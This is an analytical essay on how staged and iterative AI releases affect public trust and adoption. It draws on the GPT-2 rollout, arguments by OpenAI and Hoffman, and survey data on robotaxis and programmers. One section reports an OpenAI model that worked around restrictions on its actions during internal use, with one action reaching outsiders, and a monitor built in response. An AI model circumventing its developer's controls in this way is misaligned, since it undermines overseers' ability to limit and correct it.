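# How staged and iterative AI product release affects trust and adoption

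## What is staged or iterative release, and whose trust does it affect?

Staged release is the practice of widening access to a product in planned steps, by audience, feature, region or model size, instead of opening it to everyone at once. In AI the term dates from 2019, when OpenAI released a language model called GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. Iterative deployment is a related practice in which a company releases successive versions of a product, learns from how people use each one and applies the lessons to the next. AI companies often combine the two. They argue that people will trust a company that releases carefully, with safeguards such as filters, monitoring and usage limits, and corrects what goes wrong, and that this trust will lead more people to use its products.

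Each step of that argument links things that don't always occur together. A company can release a product carefully and get no credit for it, and people can use a product every day without trusting it.

### Ways to stage a release

Companies most often stage a release by audience. They begin with a limited preview for selected users or organisations and end with general release, when anyone eligible can use the product. They can also release it region by region, for instance because they have not yet met another country's legal requirements. Or they can hold back features, so that early customers can query a model but cannot fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). Developers of language models can also publish a small, weak version before a large one, or run the model on their own servers for a while before publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone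 with enough computing power can use to run the model independently.

The term "staged release" has become less precise. According to the online post *Staged release*, in GPT-2's day it meant publishing a less powerful model first and using the time before the next release to notice problems. For models that stay on the developer's servers, the term has no precise definition and may mean offering a weaker version, admitting fewer users or including fewer features. People therefore learn little from a company's announcement of a "staged release" unless they know which of these it means.

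Staging also doesn't determine how often a product changes. A company can iterate quickly without staging by shipping a new version to all its users every few weeks. Another might spend a year releasing one unchanged product to five groups of users in turn, which is staging without iteration. Both practices are called gradual release, but evidence about frequent updates is not evidence about limiting who gets access first.

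*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale of six levels. The scale runs from fully closed systems, which people outside the developer can't use and may not even know about, through staged release, hosted access (through a website or app), API access (a connection that lets other people's software query the model) and downloadable weights, to fully open systems, whose developers also publish the training data and other components. Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe the access a system currently allows. The more open a system is, the more outsiders can audit it and the less its developer can control what people do with it.

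For a company that hopes to learn from its mistakes, the important boundary on the scale is between hosted access and downloadable weights. A company that hosts its model can cut off a user, slow down suspicious traffic or roll back a release, withdrawing the new version and restoring the earlier one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists safety measures without explicitly recommending them. One is to start with a few users of a hosted system, so that the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. Nobody can do that with weights that strangers have downloaded, and those strangers can also remove the content filters. Restricting downloads to approved people helps only somewhat because, as Solaiman points out, researchers share files with one another.

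A plan to keep a release reversible can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Even a successful rollback only ends access to the model and does not recall fake articles or bad advice it has already produced.

### GPT-2 as a worked example

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, often coherently. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a much smaller version. It called this decision an experiment and admitted that it was unsure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy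 again in six months but set no timetable for releasing the rest. OpenAI did not use the phrase "staged release" until an update in May.

The sizes below come from a later report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's earlier posts listed the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
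|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's output |

Between stages, OpenAI studied how convincing GPT-2's text was, whether software could detect it and whether anyone was misusing it. Four research institutions worked on these questions, and on bias, under special access arrangements. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that Cornell researchers found 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The GPT-2 figure overstates what the model did unaided, because a person had picked out the better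 samples to imitate how a propagandist would work. The three larger models later scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale, from smallest to largest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The detection tool caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had earlier estimated that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hatred. It found people discussing misuse of the model, most of them with little technical understanding, but no sign that they had built anything. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method cannot detect a government or a sophisticated criminal group. Also, only the smaller models were public for most of the nine months, and a lack of abuse of a weak model is only modest evidence that a strong one would not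 be abused.

GPT-2 was a staged release with very little iteration. OpenAI had trained the largest model before the first stage began. What it learned at each stage could change the timing of the next, and did lead to the detector and some documentation. In August, OpenAI wrote that the credibility results made it more cautious. In November, it cited the small gain in credibility from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason to go ahead. By then other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it kept to its plan in order to give other developers a complete test case. OpenAI could not reverse any stage, because each one made model weights available to download.

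### Precaution or publicity

OpenAI's first announcement split AI researchers, who disagreed about whether withholding the model reduced any danger and why OpenAI had withheld it. Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, called the decision the first known case of a major research group citing safety to keep AI work secret, and reported that researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that replicating the model would mean renting 80 graphics processors for a month, at about $50,000, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore give people a couple of months to prepare, which Howard thought worthwhile. But it would shut out small organisations and many people who might have built defences, while a foreign government trying to disrupt an election could easily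 pay. Howard remained undecided. Replication did prove feasible, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done it. Some followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models, but a group that included Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, published its own. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

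The complaint about motive was based on OpenAI's conduct. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had given journalists access to the full model before academics, and had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, because in this case there was no vendor and no date for publication. The May update partly addressed the lack of a publication date, but not the other objections.

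OpenAI also had defenders. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that developers have to weigh misuse before they publish, whatever one thinks of this model. Several people took a middle view. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but set a valuable precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the process but "question[ed] whether all the fanfare was warranted". By 2024, as Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later*, anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. The barrier was short-lived, but that does not settle whether a nine-month delay was reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew how people would use such models.

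The episode shows that well-informed people can draw opposite conclusions about a company from the same cautious release. It doesn't measure trust, because the record consists of the reactions of named individuals and whatever news outlets and Twitter amplified. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post about one of the replications, warned at the time that news outlets and Twitter both select heavily for anger.

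### What trust means here

From here on, trust means willingness to depend on a product, company or institution when doing so carries a risk of harm. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which treats vulnerability as essential to trust and predictability as insufficient. For example, an employee whose boss always punishes people for reporting bad news can predict the boss's reaction, but does not trust the boss enough to share such news.

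Mayer and colleagues held that people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability at the task in question, goodwill towards the person doing the trusting (benevolence), and adherence to principles the truster accepts (integrity). They proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more with experience. The GPT-2 quarrel fits this pattern. Hardly anyone doubted that OpenAI could build language models, but critics who accused it of seeking publicity were attacking its integrity. People also differ in how readily they trust those they know nothing about, which is one reason the same release can produce such different reactions.

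All three of those judgements are perceptions. Trustworthiness is whether the product or company actually deserves trust, which no opinion survey can establish.

The 1995 model concerned two people in an organisation, and its definition assumes that the trusted party acts of its own will, which fits a company better than a piece of software. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is the standard account for machines. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. The two definitions suit different survey questions. "Is this tool accurate?" measures something close to an attitude, while "Would you let it file your tax return?" is closer to a measure of willingness.

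Lee and See also describe calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the task. Trusting a system too much or too little can be harmful. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. A release strategy that raises trust in an unreliable product therefore does not help its users, even if it increases sales.

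Adoption means starting and continuing to use a product, with or without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues observed that people cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative, when little is at stake or when someone else will punish bad behaviour. Similarly, an office worker whose employer has replaced the old software has little choice but to use the new software, even without trusting it. Conversely, an operator may trust a machine but leave it switched off because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand.

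### Trust in what, and by whom

A person can trust a chatbot to correct grammar but distrust the company that stores the conversations, fear AI in general and have no faith in the government to supervise it. A release may affect these four kinds of trust in different ways. In announcing GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text found online. If the announcement had worked as intended, people would have trusted OpenAI more and the text that systems like its own would soon produce less. EFF doubted that any single research organisation could objectively assess the effects of its own work, a doubt that a developer cannot resolve by being more careful, and wanted independent experts to have a say before such decisions were made.

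Stakeholders, the people and bodies with an interest in a release, also see different parts of it. Users see the product's answers and errors and notice when a new version behaves differently, but they see almost none of the earlier testing. Business customers also have their contract terms and can run their own trials. The company's staff see the internal test results and the arguments over whether to go ahead. Outside researchers see what the developer lets them see, which may be a paper, an API or the model's weights. Governments see what companies disclose and whatever the law or a voluntary agreement allows officials to inspect. People who never use the product see news coverage and any effects that reach them, such as a fabricated article, which they may not recognise as fabricated. In February 2019, for example, a handful of journalists had tried the full GPT-2, and most researchers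 had only the smallest version. The wider public saw headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", which EFF complained about.

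## Why might early release with safeguards build trust?

The fullest arguments for early release come from OpenAI and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI investor. OpenAI, which has explained its policy several times since 2023, argues mostly that early release makes AI safer and gives society time to adapt, while Hoffman says it leads people to trust AI.

### What OpenAI says release achieves

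In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that the world should move gradually towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), its name for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that releasing weaker systems first would let people "personally experience the benefits and downsides", give governments time to write rules, and leave developers with fewer situations where they had only one chance to get things right. OpenAI also wanted to promote the use of AI because it thought more use would do good overall, but it did not say that greater trust would lead people to adopt AI.

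OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) gave a more practical reason, which is that testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI said it therefore releases new systems, with safeguards, to a steadily growing group, and offers its most capable models through its own services and API so that it can spot misuse and respond. It also said iterative deployment had helped it bring stakeholders into the conversation about adopting AI more effectively than if they had never used it. This is close to claiming that early release builds trust, but people can also join the conversation to object.

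By March 2025, OpenAI had condensed its reasons for early release to three in *How we think about safety and alignment*: to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. OpenAI argued that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, however, OpenAI said it might keep the model in a secure setting, limit access to "trusted users", or release things the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The statement says that building human supervision into AI systems helps trust, but not that releasing them early does.

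### Hoffman's argument about trust

Hoffman adopted OpenAI's term in *Superagency*, a book he wrote with the technology journalist Greg Beato. In its introduction, *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, they argue that nobody can plan the future of AI in detail, so it makes more sense to learn along the way and correct course. They want billions of people to have hands-on access to AI and to experiment with it as they choose.

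Hoffman (2024) makes the claim about trust most clearly in *Don't fear AI*, a Times essay adapted from a lecture. Governments could use AI to track epidemics or manage scarce water, but he asks how a divided country can agree to such projects when many people have serious worries about the technology. His answer is to let people use AI themselves first. He argues that someone who has used ChatGPT to adapt a CV, teach a child fractions or make sense of an ageing parent's diagnosis develops "practical fluency and earned trust", and can then imagine AI working well in public institutions. He expects people to trust AI introduced this way more than AI that government experts introduce without consulting them.

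In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*, he said that people distrust AI because they fear losing the ability to make their own choices, and he recommended that they try the tools. He told Time that judging AI without using it is like trying to imagine the problems of flying without ever having been in an aeroplane.

Hoffman's favourite precedent is the car. Manufacturers could not have invented every safety feature before anyone drove, and they improved brakes and bodywork as accidents revealed faults. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' public conversation *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he added that this history "didn't mean no regulation". The industry resisted seat belts, and others forced it to fit them. If this process led drivers to trust cars, some of that trust was due to people who overruled the manufacturers.

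### The argument in five links

Put together, OpenAI's case and Hoffman's make a chain:

1. First-hand use gives people evidence about a product.
2. Real use exposes failures that tests miss.
3. By visibly correcting those failures, a company shows competence and good faith.
4. Small steps avoid shocks.
5. Trust raises adoption, which brings more feedback.

Neither OpenAI nor Hoffman sets the argument out in this form, and a person could accept some of the links while rejecting others.

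Before people use a chatbot, they have to judge it by advertising, news stories and films. After a few weeks of asking it about their own work, they know some of what it gets right and wrong. This evidence is best where people can already check the answers. In one of Hoffman's own examples, somebody needs help to understand a diagnosis, and that person is badly placed to notice a mistaken explanation. Success with a CV is also weak evidence about whether a government should use AI to allocate water. To test whether use informs people, a researcher could randomly give one group a reliable version of a product and another group an unreliable one. If use does inform them, the second group should end up trusting the product less, which would not always favour the company. Equal trust would mean that experience was not giving people usable evidence. Comparing users with non-users would not be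 enough, because people who choose to use AI may have trusted it more to begin with.

The claim that real use exposes new failures has support from outside the AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says it is hard to anticipate in testing all the conditions a complex model will meet. It gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate when the health-software company Epic tested it internally but did much worse in hospitals. About two years after opening its API, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A failure too rare to appear in a few thousand tests can also occur every day among millions of users. The claim would be weaker if testers already knew about the failures seen after release, or could have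 found them with a few more weeks' work, because the public would then have borne a risk that taught the company little. The sepsis tool also shows the need for care about where companies learn this way, because the people exposed to its mistakes were patients.

OpenAI's statements don't argue for the third link, that better safety leads to trust, but an argument for it is easy to build from Mayer and colleagues' account of trust. A company that finds and repairs a fault shows ability, and one that admits a fault no outsider had noticed gives some evidence of integrity, since staying silent would have been easier. According to a statement on automated vehicles published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026), a company can respond to a failure by explaining what went wrong, how it is dealing with the harm, how it is reducing future risk and what it has learned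 more broadly. The statement describes forcing victims into arbitration or buying their silence as a betrayal of trust.

Two comparisons would test whether correcting a failure builds trust. If people who hear about a failure and its repair trust the company no more than people who hear only about the failure, the repair has not increased trust. A stricter test compares the first group with people who hear about neither, because a good repair might win back most of the lost trust and still leave the company less trusted than if it had caught the fault before release. In practice, most corrections to an AI product are also invisible to users, who may notice that a chatbot answers differently without knowing that the company fixed anything.

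OpenAI's case for small steps assumes that each new system will differ only modestly from the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted this in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could be very different from anything it had released before. A technically small step can also have large social effects. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that ChatGPT set off a huge increase in AI use and spending, and that this had little to do with whether technical progress was continuous. Small steps would not be preventing shocks if serious trouble regularly followed releases that developers had considered minor,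 or if gradual releases alarmed people as much as sudden ones. The time between releases also matters, because a new version every few weeks gives users time to adjust but gives legislators almost none.

The last link is what makes early release commercially attractive, but Hoffman himself gives reasons to doubt it. In the Masters of Scale interview *Reid Hoffman on AI ‘Superagency’*, he said that people adopt a new technology when they begin to see that it is "a new, very good thing", which is a judgement about usefulness. He also expected many jobs to require AI, and said that workers who did not want to learn the new tools would unfortunately have to. If use grew while trust stayed flat or fell, that would suggest that usefulness or necessity was driving adoption.

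The feedback could also be less useful than expected. Another million users may only repeat the complaints of the first million, and those who distrust a product most will send no feedback because they never use it. Trust might even make feedback worse, because users who trust a chatbot too much stop checking its answers and so report fewer of its mistakes.

### OpenAI's pause in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives one detailed example of this kind of learning. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, at a stage when only a limited group inside the company had access. The model sometimes found ways around restrictions on what it could do, and at least one of its actions reached people outside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

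It then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Users also got better ways to inspect what the model had done.

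OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

This is good evidence that limited use can expose failures that tests miss. It also shows the advantage of a small, hosted stage, since OpenAI could stop the model for everyone at once. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI replayed failures it already knew about, which provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also gave no counts and rated the severity itself.

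The episode included no measure of trust. OpenAI did not report whether staff who had seen the failures were more willing to rely on the model after the repair, and claimed only to have learned about safety. Outsiders learned of the pause from the company, after it had restored access. Some readers might admire the candour, and others might be alarmed that a model had got past its developer's controls.

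### The dispute over GPT-2's history

The sharpest critic of OpenAI's March 2025 statement was Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had worked on the release of GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that in 2019 it had treated existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it then believed AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage replied, in posts that Nolan reported, that none of the caution was based on that belief. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he called "100% consistent" with its current philosophy.

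The record supports Brundage on the motive. OpenAI's stated reason in 2019 was misuse, and people can misuse a model whether AI advances smoothly or in leaps. But "100% consistent" slightly overstates the case, because the GPT-2 release involved so little iteration. OpenAI also seems to have changed its wording from "didn't release" GPT-2, which Mowshowitz quoted, to "initially didn't release" it. The change corrects a plain error but leaves the disputed explanation in place.

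Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was drawing a rule from it. He argued that if the company treated its earlier caution as a mistake, people who raised concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". Mowshowitz, who supported iterative deployment for the time being, noted that GPT-2's harmlessness became clear only afterwards. He said the purpose of gradual release is to find out whether a danger is real while the developer can still switch the system off. He thought the policy was sound only if the company also used it to decide when to stop.

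OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but its statements offer a partial reply. In February 2023 it had said that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, and the March 2025 statement listed ways to restrict a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes much further. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The developer would then bear the burden of proof before there is a finished model to release. OpenAI said it was still working towards the full version, a "safety case" of the kind used in other safety-critical industries.

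### Consent

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Users of an early product have chosen to use it, even if few understand that the company is still learning what can go wrong. But the product may also affect people who never chose to use it, such as someone deceived by a fake article or treated by a doctor who relied on a faulty tool. The objection is harder to dismiss because OpenAI itself wrote in April 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development.

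Hoffman answered in the Masters of Scale interview that a technology company depends on growing networks of customers, investors, employees and employees' families, which together create "the consent of the governed". This argument works for customers, who can leave, but not for bystanders, who belong to none of those networks and cannot consent through someone else's purchase. His better argument is that delay also harms people who have not consented to it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described a cheap medical assistant on every smartphone and held that developers are responsible for whatever people suffer because it arrives late.

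That reply is strongest for products with large and likely benefits, and it doesn't remove the need to ask for consent from those who bear the risk. A limited preview can come close to meeting that need if it admits only volunteers who know what they are testing. But volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than the general public, so they will miss some of the failures that public use would reveal. Even a trial inside the company can affect people who never agreed to it, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

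### Judging one's own case

A company that releases early gains customers and revenue, and it also decides whether the product is ready, which failures count as serious and whether a fix has worked. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's March 2025 statement read like "marketing".

Hoffman also has a financial interest in AI. He led the first investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, sat on its board until early 2023, sits on Microsoft's board and co-founded the AI company Inflection. Hoffman and Beato disclose all this, and Hoffman says he invests in AI because he believes it can do great good, and that his involvement has let him see its progress first-hand. He may well be sincere, but a sincere investor can still be too optimistic. Kirkus Reviews described *Superagency* as an attempt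 to establish trust in AI companies and a vehicle for "industry-friendly ideas".

One possible defence is that making AI systems safer also makes them more profitable. OpenAI reported in its early account of misuse that basic safety research had made its systems more commercially useful. This is plausible for faults that annoy paying customers, but less so for faults that harm other people, because the company may lose nothing by leaving them unfixed.

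The more convincing remedy is independent auditing. Hoffman has proposed auditors for AI companies on the model of financial auditors, with findings open to government inquiry. In February 2023, OpenAI called for independent audits before release. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. How well it answers the objection will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings OpenAI dislikes, and whether such findings ever delay a release.

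## Does using AI make people trust it more?

In most surveys, people who use AI trust it more than people who don't. This fits Hoffman's claim that people come to trust AI by using it, but the same gap would appear if people who already trusted AI were the first to try it. One-time surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. Studies that measure the same people's trust before and after they use a tool give better evidence, and experiments that randomly assign who gets the tool give the best. Support for Hoffman's claim is weaker in the before-and-after studies than in the surveys, and weakest in the experiments.

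### Comparing users with non-users

In autumn 2025 the public relations firm Edelman polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US about AI. Gary Grossman, one of its executives, concluded that "hands-on experience is the fastest route to trust", and recommended that companies offer training, pilot projects and open demonstrations. In four of the five countries, employees who said AI had helped them solve problems at work were 26 to 46 percentage points more likely to trust it than employees who said it had made no difference.

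This comparison leaves out non-users. It is between people who say AI helped them and people who say it didn't, and an employer introducing a new tool can't know in advance which group each employee will join. Trust may also affect the answers, because someone who trusts AI is more likely to act on its suggestions and to credit it when things go well.

Grossman also reported that only 18% of people who reject AI say they have had a bad experience with it, and took this to mean that their distrust is largely "anticipatory or imagined". But people can reject AI because they worry about jobs or privacy, even if it has never given them a bad answer, and good answers would not remove that worry.

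Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, allow a cleaner comparison, because a person has either ridden in one or not, and riding means depending on a machine at some risk of injury. Riders report much more confidence and comfort than non-riders. JD Power (2024), a consumer research company, found that 76% of people who had taken a robotaxi were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population who had not. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car. *America meets the self-driving car*, by the transport researchers Batur and Pendyala, also counted people who were "somewhat" comfortable. In their 2026 survey of 8,567 adults, about 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders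 would be comfortable riding alone.

Batur and Pendyala wrote that nothing mattered more to people's comfort with self-driving cars than first-hand experience. Their own figures give a reason for caution, because younger people, men and graduates were both more likely to have ridden in one and more comfortable with the cars in general. About 18% of people with a graduate degree had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3% of those with some college education or a two-year degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so, and people aged 25 to 44 were over ten times as likely as people over 65.

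### How selection can produce a gap

A made-up city of 1,000 adults shows how far this can mislead. Two hundred are enthusiasts for new technology, and 80% of them trust driverless cars. The other 800 are sceptics, and only 10% of them trust driverless cars. Half of the enthusiasts and 5% of the sceptics take a robotaxi, and the ride changes nobody's mind.

| | Riders | Riders who trust the cars | Non-riders | Non-riders who trust the cars |
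|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Sceptics | 40 | 4 | 760 | 76 |
| Everyone | 140 | 84 (60%) | 860 | 156 (18%) |

Riders trust the cars far more than non-riders do, with a gap of 42 points, but riding had no effect on trust. People who already trusted the cars were more likely to ride in them, so a survey taken before the service opened would have found the same gap between future riders and everyone else.

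Now suppose 14 of the 56 riders who had not trusted the cars do come to trust them because of the ride. Trust among riders rises to 70% and the gap grows to 52 points, but riding caused only 10 of those points. Batur and Pendyala found a gap of 51 points. Riding may well have had a larger effect in their survey than in this example, but the size of the gap doesn't show how large that effect was. Researchers can
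 adjust for age, income and education, which helps, but two graduates of the same age and income may still have felt differently about driverless cars before one of them booked a ride.

Two JD Power results come slightly closer to showing cause and effect. JD Power (2023) found that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride. This measures change in the same person, but it depends on how well people recall their earlier feelings and covers only those willing to get in, whom JD Power described as "new-tech adopters". In 2024, JD Power found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident, compared with 20% of the wider population without experience of them. Few people choose where to live because of robotaxis, so individual selection is less of a problem in this comparison. But companies choose which cities to launch in and may prefer places that welcome new technology. On the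 other hand, the non-riders in those cities include people who could have taken a robotaxi and decided against it, which would understate the effect of exposure.

National trends can't show whether riding in driverless cars increases trust either, because so few people have ridden in one. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of the 1,280 residents in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) had recently used a driverless taxi. If 7% of Americans have ridden, as Batur and Pendyala estimated, and riding had caused the whole 51-point gap in comfort, that effect would have raised the national figure by less than four points.

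The trends suggest that knowing about self-driving cars without using them isn't enough to raise trust. According to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the share of American vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% between 2024 and 2026, but JD Power's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100. AAA, the American motoring organisation, has found no steady rise in trust either. The share of Americans who would trust a self-driving car was 15% in 2022 and 9% in 2024, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, and 13% in 2025, according to AAA's *For many Americans concept of self-driving is cause for concern*. An AAA spokesman expected fears to subside as people tried the cars, which may be true, but AAA's poll did not test it.

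Hoffman hoped that good personal experiences would also make people more willing to see AI in public institutions. Batur and Pendyala's riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to support public investment in AI for transport, although selection could explain this too. Riders and non-riders were equally likely to want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and to want a way to take manual control. Riders' confidence in the cars apparently didn't make them more willing to leave decisions to the companies that run them.

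### Programmers who use AI more and trust it less

Programmers took up AI quickly, and they can often test its output by running the code. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

Developers' trust in AI tools fell as their use of them rose. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to a Stack Overflow press release (2025). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in the same survey fell from 40% to 29%, which conflicts with The Decoder's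 figures but is a similar drop.

This counts against the idea that trust simply grows with use, but it doesn't show that any individual programmer lost trust, because Stack Overflow surveys different people each year. Our World in Data points out that respondents also volunteer, so they are not a random sample of developers. A shift in the mix of countries could change average trust considerably. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If a tenth of the sample shifted from India to Germany, overall trust would fall by more than three percentage points without anyone changing their mind. The spread of AI could have a similar effect. Once the enthusiasts have all signed up, each new group of users is likely to be more doubtful than the last, which would lower the average.

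In 2026 the figures seemed to reverse. Stack Overflow (2026) wrote that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But it had changed the question. In 2025 it asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and respondents could answer that they trusted it highly or somewhat, distrusted it, or neither. In 2026 it asked how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents "as part of your workflow", and offered these answers:

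| Answer in 2026 | Share of respondents | Counted as trust by Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% | Yes |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% | Yes |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% | Yes |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | Yes |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% | No |
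| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% | No |

A programmer who thinks AI code is often wrong, and therefore checks every line, would have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. In 2026, with the same opinion, she could reasonably choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and Stack Overflow would count her among the 87%. The new question also had no neutral answer for the roughly one in five who had neither trusted nor distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025.

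Grouping the answers differently would turn the rise into a fall. In 2026, only 23% of respondents trusted AI for "many tasks", whether or not those included important decisions. Comparing that with the 33% from 2025 would make trust appear to have dropped by ten points, which would be the same mistake in the other direction. The starting figure of 31% is also puzzling, because it matches neither of the figures published for trust in 2025. The 2025 press release did give 31%, but as the share who had *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024.

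In the 2026 answers, the largest group of programmers said they check AI output before using it. Checking removes much of the risk, so this answer shows very little willingness to depend on AI. Just 7% would rely on AI for many tasks that include important decisions.

Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes gives a better trend, because its results are reported on a similar scale each year. The share of respondents who viewed AI tools favourably fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. It was 62% in 2026, a rise too small to mean much in a sample of volunteers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that daily users were more favourable, at 71%.

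The gap between daily users and the rest must be wider than nine points, since "all respondents" includes the daily users. If three-quarters of respondents used AI every day, for example, only about 35% of the others would be favourable. But selection is probably stronger here than with robotaxis, because many dissatisfied users leave the daily group. A programmer who dislikes an AI tool and stops using it is no longer a daily user, whereas someone who takes one unpleasant robotaxi ride still counts as a rider.

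### Following people over time

Researchers can see whether people's trust changes by questioning the same people repeatedly. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* with 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego. The students were learning to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code and answers questions about it. About half had never used Copilot before.

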